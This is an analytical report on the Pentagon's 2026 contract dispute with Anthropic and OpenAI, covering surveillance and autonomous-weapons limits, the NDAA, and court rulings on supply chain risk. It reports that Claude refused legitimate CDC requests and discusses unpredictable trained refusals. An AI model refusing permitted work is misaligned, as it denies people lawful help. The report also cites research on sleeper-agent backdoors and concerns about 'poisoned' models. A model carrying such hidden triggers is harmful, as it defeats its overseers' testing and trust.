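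The published clauses of OpenAI's terms do not settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a request that Pentagon lawyers consider lawful. The Pentagon could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its "full discretion" over the safety stack. If OpenAI prevailed, it would keep roughly the power that Hegseth's memo was meant to take away from developers, but would exercise it through software instead of a usage policy.

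Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to use xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published its contract. Both presumably accepted "any lawful use", since Hegseth had ordered it for every AI contract. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, but it is not publicly known whether Google or xAI accepted them.

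| Developer | Permitted use | Left to law and Pentagon policy | Left to technical safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its proposal) | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | Everything outside the two exceptions | Not specified | Amodei |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | When a weapon needs human control; most limits on intelligence work | Cloud-only use, classifiers, cleared engineers | OpenAI |
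| Google and xAI | Presumably any lawful use | Not public | Not public | Harris and Cho |

### The argument that elected officials should set the limits

Hegseth's memo gives the conclusion that lawful military uses should be free of vendors' limits, but not much of an argument for it. A defender could argue as follows:

1. Decisions about military force and intelligence should rest with officials who answer to voters.
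2. A vendor that forbids a lawful use takes part of such a decision for itself.
3. The law and the Pentagon's own rules already prevent the uses that people reasonably fear.
4. A vendor that dislikes these terms can choose not to sell.

Therefore the Pentagon should insist on all lawful uses.

Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects the first premise, and Amodei explicitly accepts most of it. He is unelected, and most people would not want a company's chief executive to choose which wars the country may fight. Hegseth and his contract negotiators are also unelected and answer to voters only through the president, while members of Congress answer to voters directly. The premise is a good reason to let officials decide rather than vendors, but it doesn't show that the official who decides should be the one who wants to use the product.

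The second premise conflates refusing to let a model run a weapon with deciding whether the country will have that weapon. If one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy another model or build its own. The premise is stronger when there are few alternatives. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and OpenAI said that several of them generally shared its red lines. If every frontier developer refuses the same lawful use, their refusal begins to work like a veto.

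The strength of the argument from democratic authority also depends on why a vendor objects. When Amodei says Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, he is making a claim about the product, and a manufacturer is often the best judge of what its product can safely do. A helicopter maker that warned against flying in icing conditions would not be usurping military command. The surveillance exception rests instead on a judgment about democracy, on which Anthropic has no special expertise. The argument is therefore stronger against the surveillance exception than against the weapons exception, even though many voters would presumably worry more about surveillance of citizens.

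Another point in the Pentagon's favour is that someone has to interpret any exception. Amodei did not define "mass" surveillance. Tracking 50 people is probably not mass surveillance and tracking a million is, but an officer with a list of 5,000 names would have to guess or ask the vendor. A commander may reasonably object to calling a company in San Francisco before an operation. But this is an argument for precise limits rather than none. "Lawful" also needs interpreting, and under the Pentagon's terms its own lawyers usually do it.

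The fourth premise would be right in an ordinary purchase. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon was entitled to choose contractors who shared its views, and promised to help it move to another supplier. But the Pentagon had threatened to do more than switch suppliers. A vendor that risks an exclusion order by declining is less free to decline than the premise assumes.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that existing law is enough. The two uses that Anthropic refused are both good tests of that claim.

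### Data that the government buys

Apps and websites collect people's locations, browsing histories and contacts, and brokers sell the records to anyone who pays, including the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether they need one for data sold on the open market. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys.

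Amodei worried about what a model could do with such data. A broker's file might contain billions of location points without names. If a base commander wanted to know who might threaten the base, the Pentagon could buy the file for the surrounding county. A model could match each phone to the house where it stays overnight, then to a workplace, a church and a clinic, and write a profile of every resident, possibly without any step being illegal. Human analysts could do this for a few suspects, but not for 300,000 people.

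A contract that allows all lawful uses without exceptions would let the Pentagon use purchased data for mass domestic surveillance unless a law forbids it. Anthropic's exception for such surveillance would rule this out. OpenAI's original clauses were unclear because they protected "private information", and the Pentagon might argue that data for sale is not private.

The amendment of 2 March is much clearer. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". That seems to cover the county. It might not cover a search for a foreign agent if the search incidentally included thousands of residents, because the surveillance of those residents would not be "deliberate".

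This amendment is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's general position. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If that is so, Anthropic's exception would not have prevented anything the Pentagon planned to do or could lawfully do. If some such surveillance is legal, as Amodei argued, then the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit on lawful use that it had refused from Anthropic.

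OpenAI presented its clause as protecting people from purchases that the law allows. The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and a defender could argue that it only restates the Pentagon's existing duties, but then it would not provide that protection.

Another possible explanation is that the dispute was about who had the authority to set limits. The Pentagon may have been willing to promise voluntarily what it wouldn't let a supplier demand. It may also have wanted a deal with OpenAI more urgently once Claude was being phased out. The published documents don't show which explanation is right.

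### A weapon that selects its own targets

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon last revised in January 2023 and can revise again. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive has never clearly defined this phrase. The directive also requires testing and, for some weapons, review by senior officials.

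If the Pentagon wanted a language model to direct a swarm of drones that picks out and attacks enemy vehicles without asking anyone, officials today would have to review the design. They would have to decide whether the judgment of the commander who launches the swarm is "appropriate". If they said no, Hegseth could revise the directive. In his January memo he also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to remove obstacles. He did not mention the directive there, but it is not set by statute either.

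OpenAI anticipated the objection that a contract referring to "Department policy" would change along with the policy. It answered that its contract cites the laws and policies as they exist today, so its system must still meet today's standards if those laws or policies change. The published wording supports this only in part. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence about human control has no date and applies wherever policy "requires" human control. If a later policy stopped requiring it, the Pentagon could argue that the sentence no longer applied, though other parts of the contract might prevent this.

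OpenAI's second answer is that autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, which its cloud-only contract does not permit. That is an obstacle for drones that have to operate under jamming, as they often do in Ukraine, but less of one where the connection holds. A model in a data centre could study the video, choose the vehicles and send coordinates to the swarm, and the drones would need only simple software to fly there. OpenAI's classifiers and engineers might catch such a use, so the protection would depend on them rather than on the cloud-only restriction.

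Anthropic's exception would not depend on the directive, but someone would have to decide when it should end. Amodei objected because the models were unreliable, and reliability can improve. He did not propose a test or a neutral judge to determine when the models had become good enough. If Anthropic alone decided, a commander could reasonably complain that a vendor was holding back a weapon that worked.

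People also disagree about what the exception covers. Ships carry defensive guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, though a sailor supervises the gun and can switch it off. Such a gun is probably not "fully autonomous" in Amodei's sense, because a human is still involved. It is an autonomous weapon system under the definition in Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, because once activated it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The bill therefore specifies that it does not prohibit supervised systems that intercept incoming threats.

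The claim that existing law is enough looks weak in both cases. The law on purchased data has an important gap, and the Pentagon can change the main rule on autonomous weapons by itself. But it doesn't follow that vendors should fill these gaps permanently, because vendors can also change their minds.

### Why not leave it to Congress?

The most natural reply to both sides is that Congress should decide. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, remain in force after a change of defence secretary or chief executive, and satisfy the premise that elected officials should set the limits. In October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which called on Congress to write safeguards for military AI into law.

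But Congress often fails to decide. The House passed a bill against government purchases of personal data in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, a House committee voted down an amendment responding to the dispute. One member objected that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

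Defenders of the Pentagon can argue that when Congress leaves a use legal, it leaves the choice to the executive. By the same reasoning, vendors are free to negotiate limits, because Congress has not required them to permit every legal use. Congress could pass such a requirement. The Senate's defence bill would do something similar for repairs by making contractors justify restrictions on technical data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. Because Congress can override a contractual limit, the limit is a stopgap and easier to defend than a permanent one.

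### The defence authorisation bill

Congress sets military policy and spending limits each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which is the most likely place for rules on military AI. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon, and this year's bills contain several attempts to turn Pentagon policies into law.

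The Senate committee's version, which it finished on 10 June, would write the review process for autonomous weapons into statute. According to Arms Control Association, the text would require that:

- operators can supervise a system and stop it;
- they can take manual control if it fails;
- the system keeps records of how it selected targets;
- the Pentagon's operational testing office checks that it works under realistic conditions;
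- the Pentagon keeps a central record of failures and near misses.

The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, from a separate bill, to ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

These provisions would make the second hard case much easier, because Hegseth could no longer abolish the review by revising a directive, and "human judgment" would have a more definite meaning. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The testing office might struggle to do the work, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

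Much would depend on the final wording. Kelly's bill, from which the committee took substantial portions, requires most of its design features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several only "when appropriate given system design". A Pentagon lawyer could use those words to exempt the drone swarm from human supervision if supervision would defeat its purpose. The bill is stricter about fielding weapons that can attack without human supervision. The head of the testing office would have to certify such a weapon, test it against deliberate attempts to deceive it, and test it again after any significant software update. The retesting requirement would matter a great deal for language models, because developers replace them every few months.

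The Senate bill would do much less about purchased data. The Arms Control Association notes that the bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several Democratic senators' bills. In the House, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), that covered both of Anthropic's concerns. The risks of advanced AI it listed included weapons that engage targets without "meaningful human control" and domestic surveillance that raises Fourth Amendment issues.

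None of these provisions would settle whether a developer may set limits stricter than the law. If the Senate text became law, a contract for "all lawful uses" would permit somewhat less than it does now. Anthropic would then have less reason to insist on its weapons exception, but its surveillance exception would matter almost as much as before.

The bill may not pass in time. The House approved its version 216 to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version and has not taken it up since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers from both parties also want to use the final bill to restrict chip sales to China, which could make agreement harder or give more members a reason to vote for the bill.

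Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pressing ahead with autonomous weapons. In a memo published on 3 December, it set milestones for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to establish by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Both versions of the bill expire if Congress does not pass a final text by 3 January 2027, and the new Democratic majorities would then have to start again. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that most of the Senate's AI provisions are based on, is in line to chair the committee.

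## When a supplier counts as a supply chain risk

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, rather than just switching to another supplier as buyers usually do. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Two courts then had to decide whether the dangers those statutes cover include a company that openly restricts its own product. Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other.

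### What a designation does

A designation affects a supplier's customers as well as the supplier. Suppose a shipyard uses Claude to check the wiring plans for a Navy destroyer. The Navy has no contract with Anthropic for this work, so switching its own staff to a different model wouldn't stop the shipyard from using Claude. A designation lets the Pentagon make the shipyard stop using Claude for the plans.

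Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it worried in 2010 that an enemy could tamper with the computer equipment the Pentagon bought from suppliers around the world. Judge Rita Lin traced this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A typical case would be a router in which a foreign intelligence service had hidden a flaw. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described the risk as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements.

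A contractor that faces an ordinary ban gets notice and a chance to respond first. Section 3252 requires neither, presumably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign and hostile. Its safeguards instead require the secretary to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

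The secretary may then exclude the supplier from national security systems, which include intelligence systems, military command systems and equipment built into weapons. He cannot ban the supplier from other agencies or forbid defence contractors to deal with it on unrelated work. Hegseth tried to forbid such dealings on 27 February, when he announced on X that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this.

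FASCSA, passed in 2018, gives executive agencies in general a similar power. They can use it to exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as from their own contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

### "An adversary" and "any person"

The two definitions of a supply chain risk are similar, but they differ at the points that decided the litigation.

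| Element | Section 3252 | FASCSA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" | Lin's order; Mondaq |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" | Lin's order; Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer |
| What the harm would affect | A national security system | Products covered by the act, and the information on them | Lin's order; Mondaq |

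A company might sell the Pentagon a translation model that it has trained never to translate phone calls between two Americans, and explain this restriction in the contract. The model would then refuse to translate such a call even if a military intelligence unit had lawfully intercepted it.

Under Lin's reading of Section 3252, the company is not a supply chain risk, because it is not an adversary and did nothing covert. Under FASCSA, as the appeals court read it in September, the same company can be a supply chain risk even though it meant no harm and hid nothing. It is a "person", it shaped the design of the model, and its choice denied the Pentagon a function that the Pentagon wanted.

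The words "any person" determine who can create the risk, but not whether that person's act has to be malicious. That depends mainly on the words "otherwise manipulate", which the judges in Washington disagreed about.

### The course of the two cases

Hegseth made both determinations on 3 March 2026. Anthropic challenged them on 9 March in two courts, because Congress requires FASCSA challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed the Section 3252 challenge in Lin's court in San Francisco.

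On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended, while the case continued, the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The Pentagon could still move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute lets officials brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

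The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran. From that day the Pentagon could enforce the FASCSA designation but not the other one.

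Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, ruling for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including one of retaliation for speech (covered in the next section), and then issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Trump had nominated Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush had nominated Henderson (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

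The two rulings don't contradict each other on what the statutes mean. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the statute she applied requires a bad motive and, in the majority's view, FASCSA does not.

### The evidence of refusals and objections

Most of the Pentagon's case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He completed it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", had questioned a military use of Claude, and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

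Lin reviewed the record behind these claims and found little support for them. Michael explained in a later declaration that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025. At that meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic was offering to loosen a restriction, so "approval role" describes the offer unfairly. But a commander might still worry about a rule he can set aside only by calling the vendor during an attack.

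In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive "questioned" a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor that supports military operations. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. If this was the same episode, the majority took it much more seriously than Lin did.

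Both courts also considered a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. A model trained to avoid helping anyone make a biological weapon might well refuse a legitimate question about a virus. But the CDC was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, while the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

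The CDC incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military system, but reasonable evidence that its training can block lawful government work. Lin had to consider sabotage, whereas the D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse. The court also resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Under that standard, even a few refusals considerably strengthen the government's case.

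### Training and access after deployment

Michael at first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or turn it off. The government did not rebut this evidence. Claude Gov includes software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

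The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 24 March, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown and wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were warning that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model. Lin took this change as a sign that officials had decided on the designation before they had a reason for it. She also noted that the Pentagon chooses when to install a new model, and that it and its cloud providers test each one first.

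People disagree about how much such testing can find. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not be sure what was in them, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, supports this concern. It showed that a model can behave well until it meets a trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. But this is true of models from any developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

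The D.C. Circuit avoided the problem of access by treating training as the manipulation. Katsas cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. Since a trained refusal is part of the model, Anthropic would not need access to the Pentagon's network for Claude to refuse an order there. This is the majority's best point, and the evidence about access doesn't rebut it.

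Katsas overstated the danger when he described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On the evidence before Lin, an installed copy of Claude does not shut down because Anthropic disapproves of something. If it declines a request, the officer can reword the request, use another model or do the work by hand. Even that delay could lead to deaths in combat, but testing before deployment is more likely to reveal a tendency to refuse than a deliberately hidden trigger.

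### Whether the supplier must intend harm

Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only malicious acts, because it ends a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Lawyers often use the specific items in a list to interpret a general phrase at the end of it. For example, most people would take a sign forbidding "knives, guns or other items" to forbid other weapons, but not umbrellas.

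The majority disagreed, holding that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". The wording partly supports this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. FASCSA also uses "manipulate" where Section 3252 uses "subvert", and one can manipulate something without meaning harm.

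Henderson thought that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as Section 3252. According to ABC News, she wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" fell outside the definition. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

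The word "upfront" is important in her argument because a buyer who knows about a restriction can refuse the product, negotiate or plan around it, while one whose router contains a hidden flaw can do none of these. That is a good reason for Congress to have created a special power for hidden threats and left ordinary contract law to handle open disagreements. Her reading also accounts for the phrase "any person" while still requiring malice. A saboteur may be a disgruntled American employee or a criminal gang, and under FASCSA an agency wouldn't have to show that either was an adversary.

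The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues for the majority's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A pilot whose targeting software fails is in the same danger whether an enemy or the vendor's ethical objections caused the failure. This is a sound reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on such a vendor, but a weaker guide to what Congress meant by a supply chain risk, since many things that endanger an operation, such as a late delivery, are not supply chain risks.

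### Less restrictive measures

Even a real risk does not justify a designation if a milder measure would deal with it. The Pentagon could instead have let the contract lapse, kept the version of Claude it had already tested, or installed new versions only after testing them for refusals. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found no discussion of such options in the record. Neither Hegseth nor Michael explained which ones they had considered, and the six identical notices to congressional committees did not identify any. Michael had also assessed the risk, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin added that on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed the company about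 a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's best reply is that many military users got Claude through other companies, so not buying from Anthropic would still have left Claude inside products the Pentagon bought from others. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that the ordinary rules on banned contractors also limit subcontracts. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, so they might have allowed some uses of Claude. The Pentagon could have closed that gap with its own contract terms, and it did not explain why those would have been inadequate.

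The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding that nothing milder would work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer complains that the court quickly dismissed the objection to that finding. The majority also ruled that the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic the advance notice FASCSA normally requires was harmless, partly because Anthropic responded afterwards and did not change Hegseth's mind. That reasoning is not very convincing, because Hegseth had already announced that "this decision is final" and was harder to persuade than he would have been before deciding.

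### Testing the majority's reading on other suppliers

If intent doesn't matter, a supply chain risk must differ from an ordinary commercial disagreement in some other way, and a few cases show how hard that difference is to find.

A supplier that declines to renew its contract seems safe even on the majority's reading, because it stops selling the product without changing it. But many suppliers now run their software on their own servers and switch it off when the contract ends. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask about a cloud provider that threatens to cut off the government for not paying its bill. The definition as the majority reads it contains no exception for unpaid bills, so on a literal reading that provider would be manipulating the operation of its service so as to deny its use. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this result, perhaps by pointing out that the government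 can keep the service running by paying.

The same firm asks whether a logistics contractor is a supply chain risk if it won't send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. That case is easier, since FASCSA mainly concerns information technology, and refusing to send staff doesn't involve manipulating it.

A product with known limits is a harder case. Suppose a company sells the Army a drone whose software keeps it below 120 metres to comply with civilian aviation rules, and the manual lists this limit. A weak motor with the same effect would involve no manipulation, but here the company has deliberately designed the drone to withhold a function. Under a test that considers what the company does but not why, it could be a supply chain risk, even though the Army read the manual before buying. Henderson's reading gives the more natural answer that the Army should buy a different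 drone.

The majority's argument is stronger for a model that refuses unpredictably. No manual can list every request that such a model will decline, so the buyer can't plan around its limits as the Army can with the drone. At the May argument Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Yet the less predictable a refusal is, the less it looks like the developer's choice. If Claude misreads a harmless question about crowd safety as a request for surveillance, its training has gone wrong in a way that affects every frontier model, and "manipulate" is an odd word for that kind of mistake.

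On the majority's reading, the secretary could probably designate OpenAI as a supply chain risk too, because its contract gives it "full discretion" over the classifiers that can block the Pentagon's requests. Katsas described the danger as a supplier preventing Claude from performing functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". That description might fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, since OpenAI agreed to all lawful purposes and could still block one of them, while Anthropic said from the start which two uses it would not allow. Nobody has suggested designating OpenAI, and whether the secretary does would depend mostly on whether he trusts the company.

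Lin objected to the Pentagon's reading of Section 3252, writing that the statute hardly limits officials if they may apply the label to any supplier they find too arrogant or too difficult to trust. FASCSA's requirement to consider milder measures could still limit them, but only if courts ask for more explanation than the D.C. Circuit did in this case.

### What contractors must do

Law firms give contractors slightly different advice. The National Law Review recommends treating the FASCSA designation as an active compliance requirement. Mondaq stresses that contractors don't have to remove Claude, or certify that they don't use it, until a Pentagon contracting officer specifically directs them to in writing. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the System for Award Management, the government's contractor database. Steptoe considers such a posting necessary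 to apply the exclusion broadly. However, contracting officers had asked some companies earlier in the year to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products.

The duties come from two standard contract clauses. A contractor whose contract includes them should:

- make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own products and its suppliers' before stating in a bid that it will not use an excluded product;
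- check the database periodically for new orders;
- report any use of an excluded product that it discovers during the work;
- stop using the product on that contract unless it has a waiver.

The prohibition covers products that a company uses "as part of the performance of the contract". If a firm's engineers use Claude to write software for the Navy, an order applied to that contract would require them to stop using it for that work. Its sales team could probably keep using Claude to draft emails to civilian customers. It is less clear whether the firm could use Claude in a payroll system that also pays the people who work on the Navy contract. The firm would do well to record which teams use Claude and for what, since it may have to show that it kept the two kinds of work apart. Steptoe report that the Pentagon has also suggested banning some systems even when nobody is using them for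 a contract, and think that this may exceed its authority.

Many companies reacted before they had any legal duty to. In the weeks after Trump's and Hegseth's posts, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude on a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these estimates as a party to the case, and they weren't fully tested because of the injunction. Trade associations told the court that their members were also having to redesign products they sold to the government.

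### How far the removal has gone

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, but they missed the deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials expected to finish moving classified work by October, and a spokesperson said that month that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

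One reason for the delay was Claude's role in the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage. Claude processed this material to identify potential targets and helped write short summaries for commanders, according to *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, an article on the Czech site EuroZprávy.cz that draws on the BBC. The military reportedly used Claude during operations against Iran. Pentagon staff also kept using Anthropic's newer models, including Mythos, while the department argued in court that the company was a danger.

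This continued use can support either side. It suggests that officials did not really expect Claude to fail in combat, a conclusion Lin drew from the government's wider cooperation with Anthropic. But the Pentagon could reply that software is hard to remove when a war effort depends on it, and that this dependence is what worried it. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded that the continued use supported Anthropic's case, and it described the government's work with the company as limited.

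Outside the Pentagon, Claude's use has grown. Several civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, dropped it within days of Trump's order, but Lin's injunctions blocked the order, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not extend to the rest of the government. Anthropic says around 500 federal, state and local government organisations now use Claude. It also told Business Today that weekly users of its government version had increased about eightfold since February, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and high percentage growth is easy to achieve from a low starting point, but there is no sign in them that the designation has deterred civilian agencies.

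## Punishment for speech or refusal of a contract term

Even a designation that fits the statute is unlawful if officials made it to punish a company for what it said. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract term and had also criticised the Pentagon in public, so both courts had to decide which of these led officials to exclude it. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that they were responding to the refusal.

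### The test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish protected speech, even by a step they could lawfully take for another reason. In her August judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin required Anthropic to show that:

- its speech was protected;
- officials did something that would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking further;
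- the speech was a substantial motivating factor in what they did.

If a company shows all this, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it lawfully could have.

Government contractors have this protection too. After a Kansas county ended its contract with a trash hauler who had criticised its commissioners, the Supreme Court ruled in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment covered him. But a government needs some control over its suppliers, so courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a buyer.

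A buyer may still reject a supplier's terms. If the hauler had refused to work on Saturdays and had written to the newspaper about the importance of a day of rest, the county could have replaced him with someone willing to work Saturdays, because it would have done the same if he had refused without writing anything. But the need for Saturday collections would not explain an order for every shop in the county to stop dealing with him.

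### Speech during a negotiation

The government argued that the case was a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, citing a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that a union's bargaining with a government can concern matters of great public importance. Amodei had published a long essay in January warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", had given the New York Times an interview on the subject on 12 February, and had explained his refusal in a public statement on 26 February. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* had already identified Lin's view that AI safety is a matter of "important public debate" as a significant help to Anthropic.

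Lin also counted as protected speech what Anthropic told the Pentagon privately about its two limits and the reasons for them. This is more debatable, because nearly every supplier that refuses a term gives a reason, so on this view almost any lost contract could become a free speech case. The test's causation requirement removes most of this difficulty, since a supplier that lost the work only because it refused the term would not meet it.

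Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the government's measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage others from speaking, so the case depended mostly on why it had taken them.

### The evidence that officials were punishing a critic

Lin treated three measures as a whole: Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, and the Section 3252 designation. She relied on the following evidence:

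- Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".
- Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's statement.
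- They announced them on social media before officials had begun the formal process.
- The measures reached agencies with no role in national security and companies' private dealings with Anthropic.
- The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

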